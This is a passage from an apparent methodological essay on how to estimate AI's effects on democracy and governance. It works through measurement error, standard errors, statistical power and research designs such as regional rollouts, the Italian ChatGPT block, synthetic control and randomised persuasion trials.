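Scores can also stay the same while a country changes. If the country in Mary and Bob's example declines from 1.0 in 2018 by 0.15 a year, Bob keeps answering 3 until 2021, when the level falls to 0.55, below his cut-off. A panel that ends in 2020 shows no decline, and one that ends in 2021 shows a sudden drop. Using five experts with different cut-offs smooths this out only partly.

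Experts also tend to judge whole periods rather than single years, and V-Dem's software lets them apply one rating to many years at once. Pemstein and colleagues therefore treat any stretch in which no expert changes a rating as a single observation when they fit the model. The published data still have a row for every year, so eight rows in a regression may reflect a single judgement.

### Carrying the uncertainty into the regression

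V-Dem advises that if the intervals of two scores don't overlap, we can be confident that the difference isn't measurement error. This rule is fairly lenient for 68 percent intervals. If two equally uncertain scores have unrelated errors and the same true value, their intervals will fail to overlap about 16 percent of the time.

Most regressions ignore the intervals and treat the median as exact. V-Dem publishes the draws, so researchers can do better:

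1. Take one draw for every country and year, and run the regression on that dataset.
2. Repeat with, say, 100 different draws, and record each coefficient and its standard error.
3. Average the coefficients to get β.
4. Add the average squared standard error to 1.01 times the variance of the 100 coefficients, and take the square root.

The 1.01 is 1 + 1/100, a small correction for using only 100 draws. Suppose that β is −0.11, the typical standard error is 0.05, and the coefficients vary across draws with a standard deviation of 0.03. The combined standard error is √(0.0025 + 1.01 × 0.0009), or about 0.058. The ratio of β to its standard error falls in absolute value from 2.2 to 1.9, so the result is no longer significant at the 5 percent level.

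Keeping each draw whole is important. The same experts rate a country in 2019 and 2020, so errors in the two scores are correlated and partly cancel in the change between them. If each score has an error of 0.05 and the errors correlate at 0.8, the error in the change is about 0.03. Mixing unrelated draws for the two years would raise it to 0.07 and make real changes harder to detect.

The ordinary standard error already reflects some of this uncertainty, because random errors in the outcome become part of the regression residuals. The combined figure is therefore conservative, but it leaves out any bias that the experts share.

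### Years that are copies

Governance indices have a simpler problem, which is that some don't appear every year. As explained earlier, Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues repeat the last UN e-government score in years without a new one. This removes the time lag from half of their comparisons between readiness and later scores:

| Readiness from | Outcome labelled | Outcome actually from | Real lag |
|---|---|---|---|
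| 2019 | 2020 | 2020 | One year |
| 2020 | 2021 | 2020 | None |
| 2021 | 2022 | 2022 | One year |
| 2022 | 2023 | 2022 | None |

Suppose a government opens an online tax portal that raises its 2022 e-government score, and the compilers of the readiness index also credit it for the portal in 2022. The last row then appears to show readiness predicting better e-government a year later, even though both scores reflect the same portal. The e-government data may even be older than the readiness data, since the UN has to collect its data before publishing them.

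Filling in the missing years by drawing a straight line between published scores can make an effect appear before its cause. If a portal that opens in 2022 raises a country's score from 0.60 in 2020 to 0.70 in 2022, the line gives 0.65 for 2021, a year before the portal opens. It is safer to keep only the years with new scores and study two-year changes, although this leaves far fewer observations.

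### Counting reported failures

Some researchers avoid experts' ratings by counting events. Democratic Erosion (2025), a guide to measuring democratic decline, notes that event data can show what happens in more detail but are hard to combine for comparisons between countries. Counting events is also difficult with AI because someone has to notice an event and report it before it can be counted.

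*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) studies ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024, with 80 observations. It relates a country's score for online government services, one of the three parts of the UN index, to whether the AI Incident Database contains any incident for that country in the following year. The database collects AI failures and controversies from press and other public reports.

A service score 0.1 higher is associated with a probability of any recorded incident about 10 percentage points lower (standard error 5). This is not significant at the usual 5 percent level, even before accounting for the small number of countries (ten). In a second model, the same difference in score is associated with roughly half the odds of an incident, and the result is significant. But that model uses only six countries and 48 observations, because the other four had incidents either in every year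 or in none.

Niu argues that digital administrations handle failures internally, so fewer of them reach the public. The data would look the same if these administrations had fewer failures. For example, if a country has 20 AI failures a year and the press reports half of them, the database records 10. It would record 5 if better administration halved either the number of failures or the share that journalists hear about. Niu accepts that the data can't separate the two explanations, and describes the analysis as a plausibility probe.

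Niu supports the second explanation with Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised false debts against welfare recipients, and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Both happened in countries with very high e-government scores, and in both cases harm built up for a long time before it became a public scandal. These cases show that serious failures can exist when there are few public signs of trouble, but not that digital administration usually reduces those signs. They are also an odd sample for studying concealment because both eventually became public.

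Niu also reports that online services have no clear link with the number of incidents once at least one has occurred, and concludes that they affect whether failures become visible rather than how many do. But this model uses all 80 observations, which must include country-years with no incidents, because otherwise the first outcome, whether any incident occurred, would not vary.

The timing is doubtful too. Niu's main models include a linear time trend instead of year fixed effects. If incident reports jumped everywhere after ChatGPT came out, a linear trend would absorb only part of the jump, and the rest could create a spurious association with changes in the service scores in those years. The service scores come out only every two years, and Niu doesn't explain how the annual panel fills the gaps. If it repeats old scores, the stated one-year lag is two years in every second observation.

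Repeating the analysis with a constant for each year would be an easy first check. Distinguishing countries with few failures from countries where failures go unreported would require a record that doesn't depend on journalists, such as court rulings or complaints to an ombudsman in the same ten countries.

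## How much can a few years of data on fewer than 200 countries show?

A panel of 97 countries over four years has 388 rows but much less information than 388 independent observations, because a country's score usually changes little from year to year and neighbouring countries tend to change together. When standard errors account for this, most country panels can detect only large effects, so a null result is weak evidence against smaller ones.

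### Why rows aren't independent observations

If someone pasted a second copy of a dataset below the first, β would stay the same. Its conventional standard error, which measures how much β would vary by chance, would shrink by about 30 percent, even though the copy adds no new information.

When a score changes slowly, each extra year of data also partly repeats the previous year's. *Panel data models with randomly generated groups* (2025) estimates, from data on 97 countries from 1975 to 2000, that about 90 percent of a difference in Freedom House's political rights score carries over from one year to the next.

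Country fixed effects don't remove a shock that lasts for a few years. If a security law lowers a country's democracy score by 3 points from 2022 to 2024, three rows of data reflect one event. If the same country published its AI strategy in 2022, all three rows will seem to link AI with democratic decline.

Shocks can also cross borders. Soldiers seized power in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger between 2020 and 2023, and each coup may have encouraged the next. Year constants don't remove a regional wave like this.

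The number of countries limits precision more than the number of rows does. Doubling the number of countries would cut the standard error by about 30 percent, but the world has fewer than 200.

### Standard errors that allow for this

To calculate a standard error, you multiply the adjusted X by the remainder (the part of the score that the regression doesn't explain) for each country and year. If a country's four products are all +1, the conventional formula squares them and then adds, which gives 4. Clustering by country adds them first and then squares, which gives 16. If every country's four products were identical, positive in some countries and negative in others, the clustered standard error would be √(16/4) = 2 times as large as the conventional one.

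Zakharkina tried several kinds of standard error on the same TWFE coefficient:

| Standard error | What it allows for | What it needs | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Nothing | Unrelated rows | 0.071 |
| Clustered by country | Any relation between a country's years | Many countries | 0.198 |
| Clustered, with the CR2 small-sample correction | The same | Fewer countries | 0.228 |
| Driscoll–Kraay | Related countries and related nearby years | Many years | 0.203 |

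The regression picks β to make the remainders small, so they understate the true errors, and CR2 scales them back up. The adjustment that usually accompanies CR2 estimates how many independent pieces of information the standard error rests on. In Zakharkina's model without year constants, the estimate was about 31 for a panel of 97 countries, probably because a minority of countries accounted for most of the movement in readiness.

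Driscoll–Kraay standard errors multiply each country's regressor by its residual, add up these products within each year, and measure how much the yearly totals vary. This allows for any correlation between countries, but the method needs many yearly totals, and Zakharkina has four. Zakharkina describes these errors as conservative in a short panel, but with few years they are more often too small. *Building Institutional Legitimacy* uses them for 22 countries from 2020 to 2024, which gives five totals.

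A researcher could instead cluster standard errors by region, to allow for correlation between neighbouring countries. But the world has only ten or so regions, and so few clusters often make the standard errors unreliable.

### What goes wrong with ten clusters

With ten clusters, the clustered standard error is based on only ten numbers, so it is very uncertain. Researchers usually call a coefficient significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. With ten equally influential clusters, that rule gives a false positive about 8 percent of the time instead of 5, and the right threshold is about 2.26. This problem applies directly to Niu's study of AI incidents, which has only ten countries.

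The error is much larger if only one of the ten countries adopts the treatment. The regression then fits that country's average change exactly, so the products of its residuals and the treatment variable add up to zero. The clustered standard error therefore leaves out the uncertainty about the country that matters most to the estimate.

Two alternatives work better with few clusters. A cluster jackknife leaves out one country at a time and measures how much β changes. In simulations with 50 clusters of very different sizes, *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) found that jackknife-based methods performed well. A wild cluster bootstrap randomly flips the signs of all of a country's remainders together, re-estimates β, and repeats this many times to check how often chance produces a result as extreme as the real one. According to *What's Trending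 in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), it can work with as few as five clusters, but the clusters must be very similar, and it may fail when few of them are treated.

### The smallest effect a panel can detect

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study would have an 80 percent chance of finding significant. It is about 2.8 standard errors. An estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant. If the true effect were exactly that large, only about half of all estimates would be significant. Raising that share to 80 percent requires a true effect another 0.84 standard errors larger.

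We can work this out for Zakharkina's TWFE result from the published figures:

1. A p-value of 0.198 means that the coefficient is about 1.29 standard errors from zero.
2. The coefficient is −0.000846, so the standard error is 0.000846 / 1.29, or about 0.00066.
3. Multiplying by 2.8 gives about 0.0018 per point of readiness, or 0.018 for ten points.

A change of 0.018 on the 0-to-1 governance index is large, because the index has a standard deviation of only about 0.018 after removing country and year averages (the square root of 0.12184 / 388). A ten-point rise in readiness would have to shift governance by as much as governance typically moves for all reasons combined.

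Few countries' readiness changed by close to ten points, though. For a more typical rise of 2.2 points, the minimum detectable effect is 0.004, about a quarter of the index's typical change.

### What the null result excludes

The result does rule out a large benefit within the same year. Across countries, a readiness score ten points higher is associated with a governance score about 0.085 higher. An effect that size within countries would have been about 13 standard errors from zero and easily detected.

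If a ten-point increase in readiness truly lowered governance by 0.01, a study like this would find a significant result only about a third of the time.

Noise in the readiness score widens the limits. If half of the within-country variation in readiness were recording error, as in the earlier invented example, the minimum detectable effect for a ten-point change in readiness would rise to 0.037, and the confidence interval would widen to run from −0.043 to +0.009.

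Low power also makes significant results misleading. In this panel, the estimated effect of a ten-point change has to be at least 0.013 from zero to be significant. If the true harm is 0.005, every significant estimate of harm is at least 2.6 times the true value. The published estimates would then exaggerate the harm when journals publish mostly significant results, even if every researcher calculated correctly.

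Researchers sometimes calculate a study's power by assuming that the true effect equals the estimate. Power calculated this way depends only on the p-value, so it adds no information. For example, any result with a p-value of 0.198 has a power of about 25 percent by this method.

### Do longer panels solve this?

In *What Can We Learn about the Effects of Democracy Using Cross-National Data?*, Doucette (2024) tested how large democracy's effect on income would have to be for a country panel to detect it, using data on about 180 countries from 1800 to 2015. Doucette randomly paired one country's income history with another's democracy history, so that the two had no real connection, then added an effect of known size and counted how often TWFE found it.

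| Countries in the panel | Smallest effect with 80 percent power |
|---|---|
| 180 | About 16 percent higher income per head |
| 125 | About 18 percent |
| 75 | About 24 percent |

Earlier studies had estimated effects of about 12 to 15 percent, so even two centuries of data were not quite enough. Doucette found similar problems with V-Dem's electoral index.

These figures are about democracy's effect on income, so they don't apply to AI's effect on democracy. But Chehoudi's sample of 72 countries over 14 years is smaller in both countries and years. Differences between groups are even harder to detect. In Doucette's simulations, statistical power was too low to detect a huge difference between two groups' effects even when the average effect was 16 percent. Chehoudi suggests a difference of this kind, that parliamentary systems cope better with AI than presidential ones.

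Statistical power is similarly low in simulated business panels. In *Beyond the Illusion of Power*, Ghose Chowdhury (2026) simulated a yes-or-no treatment with an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, using ten periods of data with mildly persistent errors. With 100 units, two-way fixed effects (TWFE) detected the effect 20 percent of the time. Reaching 80 percent took 500 units, more than twice the number of countries in the world.

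Anyone planning an AI study could use Doucette's method before running the real regression. They would shuffle the AI scores between countries, add an effect they consider plausible, and check how often their regression detects it.

### A reanalysis of 49 published studies

Chiu, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Panel Analysis under Parallel Trends*, re-examined published panel studies. They found 102 articles from 2017 to 2023 in three leading political science journals that used observational panel data with a yes-or-no treatment. Of these, 64 used two-way fixed effects (TWFE), and they could reproduce the main result of 49. Of the other 15, 11 had incomplete data and four didn't replicate.

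They compared TWFE with six newer estimators: those of Sun and Abraham, Callaway and Sant'Anna, and de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, plus stacked difference-in-differences, imputation, and PanelMatch, which compares units with the same treatment history. Only imputation worked for all 49 studies. They also tested whether trends differed before treatment and whether effects persisted after treatment ended, and applied Rambachan and Roth's sensitivity analysis.

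| Finding | Studies |
|---|---|
| Imputation estimate has the opposite sign to TWFE | 0 of 49 |
| Not significant with TWFE | 1 of 49 |
| Not significant with imputation | 12 of 49 |
| Parallel trends highly implausible | At least 6 of 49 |
| Effect can't be told from zero if trends stay as far apart as just before treatment (M = 0) | 21 of 42 |
| Effect can't be told from zero if the gap can also change by half the largest earlier change (M = 0.5) | 34 of 42 |

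The negative-weights problem rarely reversed a result in practice, but the size of the estimated effect often changed. The imputation estimate was the same as the TWFE estimate on average, but ranged from a quarter of it to more than double. Imputation's standard errors were also larger in most studies, by 8 percent at the median.

Chiu and colleagues could compare most of the estimators directly in eleven studies with staggered adoption. In three of them, at least one newer estimate had the opposite sign to TWFE, and in one of those three a reversed estimate was statistically significant. Another of the three, a worldwide study of electoral gender quotas and government spending, resembles a study of national AI strategies. Its reversed estimates were tiny and statistically insignificant.

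A study can fail the test in the last row of the table even if its trends were parallel, because the benchmark comes from noisy estimates for the years before treatment. The row therefore doesn't show that 34 studies are wrong. Chiu and colleagues conclude that most of these studies lack the power to rule out modest departures from parallel trends.

Cross-country AI studies probably do worse on this test, because the median study in the reanalysis had 317 units, more than any panel of countries can have. The reanalysis also leaves out treatments that come in degrees, such as AI scores.

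### One dataset, hundreds of regressions

Zakharkina's two fixed-effects models produced nine p-values, from 0.031 to 0.228, depending on the standard error and on whether the model included year constants. A researcher who reported only the p-value of 0.031 could have claimed that AI readiness harms governance. Zakharkina reported all nine and concluded that the evidence was weak.

Most researchers can choose among many versions of the same regression. Suppose they can pick from three AI indices, three democracy indices, three starting years and three lags, and can include or leave out each of three control variables. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 8 = 648 regressions. If AI has no effect and each test has a 5 percent false positive rate, about 32 of them will be statistically significant on average. A researcher who tries a few versions and stops at the first significant one also raises the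 chance of a false positive, even without intending to mislead anyone.

Published work shows signs of selection. In the reanalysis, a sizeable minority of the original estimates were about 1.96 standard errors from zero, the usual threshold for statistical significance. Studies that fell just short may have gone unpublished.

Small choices can also determine whether a study finds an effect at all. Prominent studies had reported that public support for democracy rises when democracy erodes and falls when it deepens. *Revisiting the Evidence on Thermostatic Response to Democratic Change* (2024) found little or no support for this after replacing a few coding decisions with equally reasonable ones.

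Pesaran and Smith (2026), in *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited*, repeated the analysis in a well-known study of democracy and economic growth. The original estimate of the long-run effect was almost three times its standard error. With a method that lets world events affect countries differently, the democracy coefficient was 1.65 times its standard error, or 1.27 times when they left out the yearly average of democracy across countries.

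A multiverse analysis runs every reasonable version of an analysis and publishes all the results. Doucette did this for democracy and income. On average, the estimates put democracies 9 percent richer, and the middle half ranged from 5 to 13 percent. The best-known published estimate, 15 percent, is above that range. There may have been good reasons for the choices behind it, but readers can now see that most other choices give a smaller number.

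Researchers should choose the set of regressions before looking at the results, or they can pad it with versions that favour their conclusion. They should leave out versions with a known flaw, such as a control variable that AI itself affects or an AI index that shares data with the outcome. If all 648 regressions omit the same confounder, they can still all give the same wrong answer.

Shuffling can also show how many significant results to expect by chance. Suppose 200 of the 648 regressions show a significant harm (an invented number). Because the regressions share the same data, false positives tend to occur together, so even 200 could be due to chance. The researcher can shuffle the AI histories between countries 1,000 times and rerun all 648 regressions each time. If 150 of the shuffled datasets also produce 200 or more significant harms, the original 200 are fairly unremarkable.

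## Which research designs give more credible estimates?

Running many versions of a cross-country regression shows how much the answer depends on the researcher's choices, but every version compares countries that adopted AI for their own reasons. More credible designs use differences in AI use that arise for reasons unrelated to politics, such as thunderstorms, a regulator's order or a lottery. These designs usually answer a narrower question, and the outcomes they can measure are often only distantly related to the quality of a country's courts or elections.

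### Regions of the same country

Technology often reaches some regions years before others, which allows a subnational rollout design. Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2019), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, used it to study 3G, the first mobile networks that let people browse freely and watch video on a phone. Their estimand is the effect of full 3G coverage, compared with none, on the chance that a resident has confidence in the national government. They proceeded as follows:

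1. For 2,232 regions in 116 countries, calculate the share of people covered by 3G in each year from 2008 to 2017.
2. Match these shares to 840,537 people's answers in the Gallup World Poll.
3. Regress confidence on coverage, with a constant for each region and each year and controls for income, unemployment and personal characteristics.

The coefficient was −0.063. Coverage rose by 39 percentage points in the average region, so the rollout lowered confidence by an estimated 0.063 × 39, or about 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51 percent.

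The key assumption is that the timing of the rollout is unrelated to anything else that changes people's attitudes. Operators may build first where incomes are growing, for example, and growth may affect confidence. Guriev and colleagues tested the assumption by adding a constant for each country in each year, which AI researchers could also do. This compares only regions of the same country and so removes the effects of national events such as coups and elections. The estimates shrank, but five of six measures of approval still showed a significant fall.

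"3G Internet and Confidence in Government" also includes a placebo test with 2G, the older network that carries calls and texts but very little internet. If confidence fell only because phone masts went up in places that were changing anyway, it should also have fallen where 2G expanded. Instead, approval was slightly higher in those places.

Finally, Guriev and colleagues used lightning as an instrument, because lightning strikes damage equipment and slow the 3G rollout, especially in poorer countries. In those countries, the estimate was −0.329 with the instrument and −0.120 without it. They suggest that people in regions where lightning delays 3G are less informed to begin with, so new information affects them more. Errors in the coverage data could also explain the gap.

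In their event study of regions where coverage jumped by more than 50 points in a year, approval fell after the jump but not before it. They calculate that the test would usually detect a trend before the jump if it was at least half the estimated effect per year, but it could miss a slower one.

A staggered-rollout design suits AI that arrives place by place, such as police cameras or software that screens benefit claims. It works poorly for chatbots, because they became available to everyone with an internet connection at about the same time. Using lightning frequency as an instrument wouldn't solve this, because lightning slows the spread of mobile internet, which affects social media and other online services as well as AI.

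Government approval is also not a close measure of institutional quality. 3G lowered approval only where the internet was uncensored, and it raised approval in the least corrupt countries. Guriev and colleagues argue that people were learning about real corruption. If so, lower approval could be a first step towards holding a government to account, and could eventually go with a higher democracy score.

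"3G Internet and Confidence in Government" also studies election results, which are closer to institutions than survey opinions are. Across 102 parliamentary elections in 33 European democracies, a decade of 3G expansion lowered the incumbent party's vote share by about 4.7 percentage points in the average region. But the design compares regions, so its outcome can't be a national democracy index, which has only one value per country and year.

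### Police AI and the weather

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studies whether facial recognition helps Chinese authorities prevent unrest. Its procurement data cover 2013 to 2019, before ChatGPT, so it is early evidence about one kind of AI.

A simple regression of unrest on police AI would be misleading, because police buy the technology where unrest occurs. Beraja and colleagues found that a one standard deviation (SD) rise in a prefecture's unrest was followed by 0.20 SD more AI procurement in the next quarter.

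They therefore asked a different question, which was whether weather that usually favours protest leads to less unrest where police already have more AI. The estimand is how much an extra unit of police AI weakens the effect of the weather. The steps are:

1. Count unrest events in each prefecture and quarter, using a database of news reports (9,267 events from 2014 to 2020).
2. Predict unrest from local weather, combined with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China on the same day.
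3. Regress actual unrest on this prediction, the AI that police had bought by the previous quarter, and the two multiplied together, with constants for each prefecture and quarter.

With all variables measured in SDs, the coefficient on protest-friendly weather was 0.92 and that on its product with the stock of police AI was −0.23. In a prefecture with an average stock, a one-SD improvement in the weather raises unrest by 0.92 SD. Where the stock is one SD higher, the same improvement raises unrest by 0.92 − 0.23 = 0.69 SD, about a quarter less.

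Although police can't control the weather, they do choose whether to buy AI. The key assumption is therefore that prefectures with a lot of AI would have responded to the weather as other prefectures did if they hadn't had it. This assumption would fail if the same police forces had also become better at ordinary crowd control.

As a placebo test, Beraja and colleagues repeated the analysis with AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, and got a small, insignificant coefficient of −0.04. This supports their interpretation, but the main estimate has a standard error of 0.12. If the two estimates' errors are unrelated, the coefficients differ by only about 1.5 standard errors, so the estimates for police AI and other public-sector AI aren't clearly different. Controlling for past police hiring barely changed the result.

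The outcome is unrest that news outlets reported. If surveillance also made people less willing to talk to journalists, some of the apparent fall in unrest would be a fall in reporting. The design also compares prefectures under the same one-party government, so it can't show whether facial recognition keeps that government in power or weakens national institutions.

The later study of trade in surveillance AI compared countries with different institutions. Beraja and colleagues found that imports of this technology were associated with weakening electoral institutions in autocracies and weak democracies, but not in mature democracies. However, the study has no outside source of variation, like the weather, to separate AI's contribution from that of the government's other efforts to gain control.

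### When access stops overnight

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and the service returned in late April. Neighbouring countries kept access, so researchers could compare Italians with other Europeans before, during and after the block. This comparison estimates how losing official access affected Italian users during those weeks.

Three analyses used records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. An early draft, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), found a large fall in output. A revised version with more users, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), replaced that result. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed developers for longer.

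| Study | Users | Period | Effect of the block on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first version | Over 8,000, in Italy and other European countries | Hourly data around the block | Down about 50 percent for two business days, then recovered |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, revised version | Over 36,000, in Italy, Austria, France and Spain | Four working days before and four after | No significant overall change |
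| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022, in Italy, France and Portugal | Eight weeks before, four during and four after | Down 6.4 percent |

The revised study and Bonabi and colleagues also report different effects on beginners, so studying a sharp, unexpected event doesn't guarantee a clear answer. In the revised study, less experienced Italian users became more active without ChatGPT, with the share active on a given day rising by about 2 percentage points from 23 percent. Bonabi and colleagues found that beginners gained the most productivity from having it. Losing ChatGPT might prompt beginners to work harder for a few days and then slow them down, but the results might also differ because the studies use different samples and measures of output.

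The key assumption is that Italian users and users in neighbouring countries would have followed parallel trends if Italy had not lost access. Only one country lost access, so any other Italian event in the same week could produce a false effect. The revised study clusters its standard errors by user, which doesn't account for shocks that affect all Italian users at once, such as a strike.

Kreitmeir and Raschky repeated the analysis for two periods without a block and found little effect. Two placebo periods are too few to show how often Italy diverges from its neighbours by chance. Running the same comparison for every week of the previous year would show how unusual the week of the block was.

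Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues made a tighter comparison in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*. They found that during the block, Italian financial analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same firm. News about the firm reaches both groups, so it can't easily explain the gap.

The block also didn't remove all AI. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, jumped in Italy, and rival chatbots remained available. As a made-up example, suppose that 30 percent of developers used ChatGPT and a third of them got around the block. Only 20 percent of developers would then have lost access, so a 1 percent fall in average output would mean a 5 percent fall for those who lost access, provided nobody else was affected. A study of a block therefore generally measures less than the full effect of losing AI.

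Daily outcomes suit these events because a four-week block provides 28 days of data, while an annual democracy score is a single number for the whole year. Suppose a full year of chatbot access lowers a country's score by 0.02 on a 0-to-1 index. A 28-day block that completely removed the harm would raise that year's score by 0.02 × 28/365, or about 0.0015, which is far too little to detect. Slow effects, such as a gradual loss of trust in newspapers, might not reverse at all within a month.

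A country comparison also needs countries that keep access. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June 2026, and the models returned on 1 July. If users in every country lost them on the same day, there is no comparison country, but researchers could still compare people who had relied heavily on the models with people who hadn't. If only some countries lost access, a design like the Italian one would be possible, though users everywhere could switch to other companies' models.

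### Exposure fixed before a global release

When a new AI system reaches every country at once, it may still matter more in some of them. A shift-share design predicts how much it matters from facts that predate the release. One version combines a country's mix of jobs with the worldwide progress of AI in each job:

Z_it = Σ_j s_ij × g_jt

Here the share s_ij is the fraction of country i's workers in occupation j before the release, the shift g_jt measures how much AI can do in that occupation by year t anywhere in the world, and Σ_j means adding up over the occupations. The researcher then regresses the outcome on Z, with constants for each country and year, to estimate the effect of one more unit of predicted exposure.

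Suppose there are only two occupations, and AI's capability rises from 0 to 0.40 in office work and from 0 to 0.05 in farming. These numbers are invented.

| Country | Office share | Farming share | Z after the release | Change in democracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 + 0.02 = 0.26 | −2.0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.08 + 0.04 = 0.12 | −0.6 |

A's score fell by 1.4 points more than B's and its exposure rose by 0.14 more, so β = −1.4 / 0.14 = −10. An increase of 0.1 in exposure goes with a one-point drop in the score.

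Either the shares or the shifts must be as good as random. An argument that relies on the shares assumes that, without AI, democracy would have changed equally in countries with many office workers and countries with few. An argument that relies on the shifts assumes that AI's progress in each occupation is unrelated to whatever else affects the countries that specialise in it. The second argument also requires many separate shifts, so that chance events in individual occupations average out. A single release such as ChatGPT improves writing, translation and coding together, so it provides few separate shifts, and a study of it relies mostly on the shares.

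The shares are hard to defend as random. Murugan and colleagues use a similar formula, and their scores range from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg. Office and knowledge work accounts for 61 percent of jobs in the United States and 5 percent in Mozambique, and the two countries' politics could easily diverge for reasons unrelated to AI. A researcher using these scores should also recalculate them with employment data from before the release, because Murugan and colleagues use the most recent figures, and AI itself may have changed those shares.

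Comparing firms within one country makes the assumption easier to believe. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that Italian firms more exposed to generative AI underperformed less exposed ones by about 9 percent during Italy's block on ChatGPT. This relies on no other setback, such as a fall in technology shares, hitting the more exposed firms in the same weeks. Comparing them with similarly exposed French firms would be a useful check.

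Share prices reflect the losses investors expected firms to suffer, so they are a poor measure of institutions. A job-based exposure score could also miss the uses of AI that matter most for democracy. For example, a country where most people farm could have a low score even if the police use AI to watch every street in the capital.

### One country and a weighted blend of others

When only one country adopts a policy and no single neighbour resembles it, the synthetic control method can estimate the policy's effect on that country in each year after adoption. It compares the country with a weighted average of several others. The weights, which are usually non-negative and add up to 1, are set so that the average matches the country's scores before adoption. The same weighted average is then used to predict what would have happened without the policy.

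Suppose that country T adopts a national AI system in 2022 and that A and B don't (another invented example).

| Year | T | A | B | 0.75 × A + 0.25 × B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 65 | 70 | 50 | 65 |
| 2021 | 62 | 66 | 50 | 62 |
| 2022 | 56 | 62 | 50 | 59 |

The weight w on A must satisfy 70w + 50(1 − w) = 65, so w = 0.75, which also matches the 2021 scores. The estimated effect is 56 − 59 = −3. An ordinary difference-in-differences that weights A and B equally would give −6 − (−2) = −4, because it does not account for T already falling faster than their average.

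The key assumption is that the weights that matched the adopting country's outcomes before adoption would have kept matching them afterwards without the policy. Researchers test the estimate with placebos, in which they pretend that each comparison country adopted the policy, build a blend for it from the others, and measure the gap between the two. Countries that the method fits badly before adoption will also have large gaps afterwards, so researchers usually divide the gap after adoption by the gap before it.

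*Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, 2010) estimates the effect of California's 1988 tobacco control programme by comparing the state with a weighted blend of other states. The blend was about 33 percent Utah, 23 percent Nevada, 20 percent Montana, 16 percent Colorado and 7 percent Connecticut. By 2000, Californians were buying about 26 fewer packs of cigarettes per person per year than the blend predicted. Among California and 38 comparison states, California had the largest ratio of prediction error after the programme to prediction error before it. If the programme had been assigned to a state at random, the chance of picking the state with the largest ratio would have been 1/39, or about 2.6 percent.

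With a democracy index, a researcher may have ten yearly scores from before adoption and thirty possible comparison countries. Many different blends of those countries could match the ten scores almost perfectly, some by chance. A close fit is therefore weaker evidence than it was for California, where the researchers had 19 years of cigarette sales. The placebo tests are also limited, because with 19 comparison countries the smallest possible p-value is 1/20.

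Some recent estimators combine synthetic control with difference-in-differences. Sun, Xie and Zhang (2026) propose one in *Difference-in-Differences Meets Synthetic Control* that is valid if either method's assumption holds. It compares the treated group's change since the last year before treatment with a weighted average of the comparison groups' changes. If all the groups would have changed by the same amount without treatment, any weights that add up to 1 give the right estimate. If the groups have different trends but the synthetic control weights are right, the weighted average still matches the change the treated group would have had without treatment. In the example, T changed by −6 and the weighted average by 0.75 × (−4) + 0.25 × 0 = −3, so the estimate is again −3.

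The method proposed by Sun and colleagues needs data on many individuals in each group, and at least as many time periods as comparison groups. It would work for a survey that asks thousands of people in each country whether they trust the courts, but not for an index with one score per country. Sun and colleagues applied it to Alaska's 2003 minimum-wage increase and found no statistically significant immediate effect on family income.

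A coup in T in 2022 would violate both assumptions. Neither a combined estimator nor a set of placebos can separate the effect of the coup from that of the AI system, so a study of one country must also closely examine what else happened there that year.

### Randomised trials

A randomised trial avoids self-selection because chance decides who gets the treatment. The researcher compares the groups' average outcomes to estimate the average effect on the people in the trial. The key assumptions are that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome, and that people don't drop out for reasons related to the treatment.

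In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with an AI model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in an election. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. A model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar trials in Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the model's candidate moved by about 10 points. The models persuaded mainly by offering facts and evidence, though some of their claims were false.

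These are large effects for a single conversation, but they don't directly show how much chatbots would affect an election. The participants had agreed to take part and were shown the chatbot's arguments, whereas most voters can ignore a campaign's chatbot. If 5 percent of likely Trump voters had such a conversation and responded as the participants did, the group's average would move by 0.05 × 3.9, or about 0.2 points. The other campaign would probably use chatbots too, and journalists might expose the false claims.

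An effect on an election also differs from an effect on democracy. A democracy index rates whether an election was free and fair, and persuasion can change who wins without changing that rating. But if people came to believe that chatbots decide elections, they might stop accepting the results even if few votes had changed. That belief would also spread to the trial's control group, so comparing the two groups would not detect it.

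Public services allow randomisation on a larger scale. A government that can't install AI in every benefits office at once could draw lots to decide the order. Athey and Imbens (2018) show in *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption* that when adoption dates are random, the standard difference-in-differences method gives an unbiased estimate of a weighted average of causal effects. They also show that the usual clustered standard errors are then too large, so they overstate the estimate's uncertainty.

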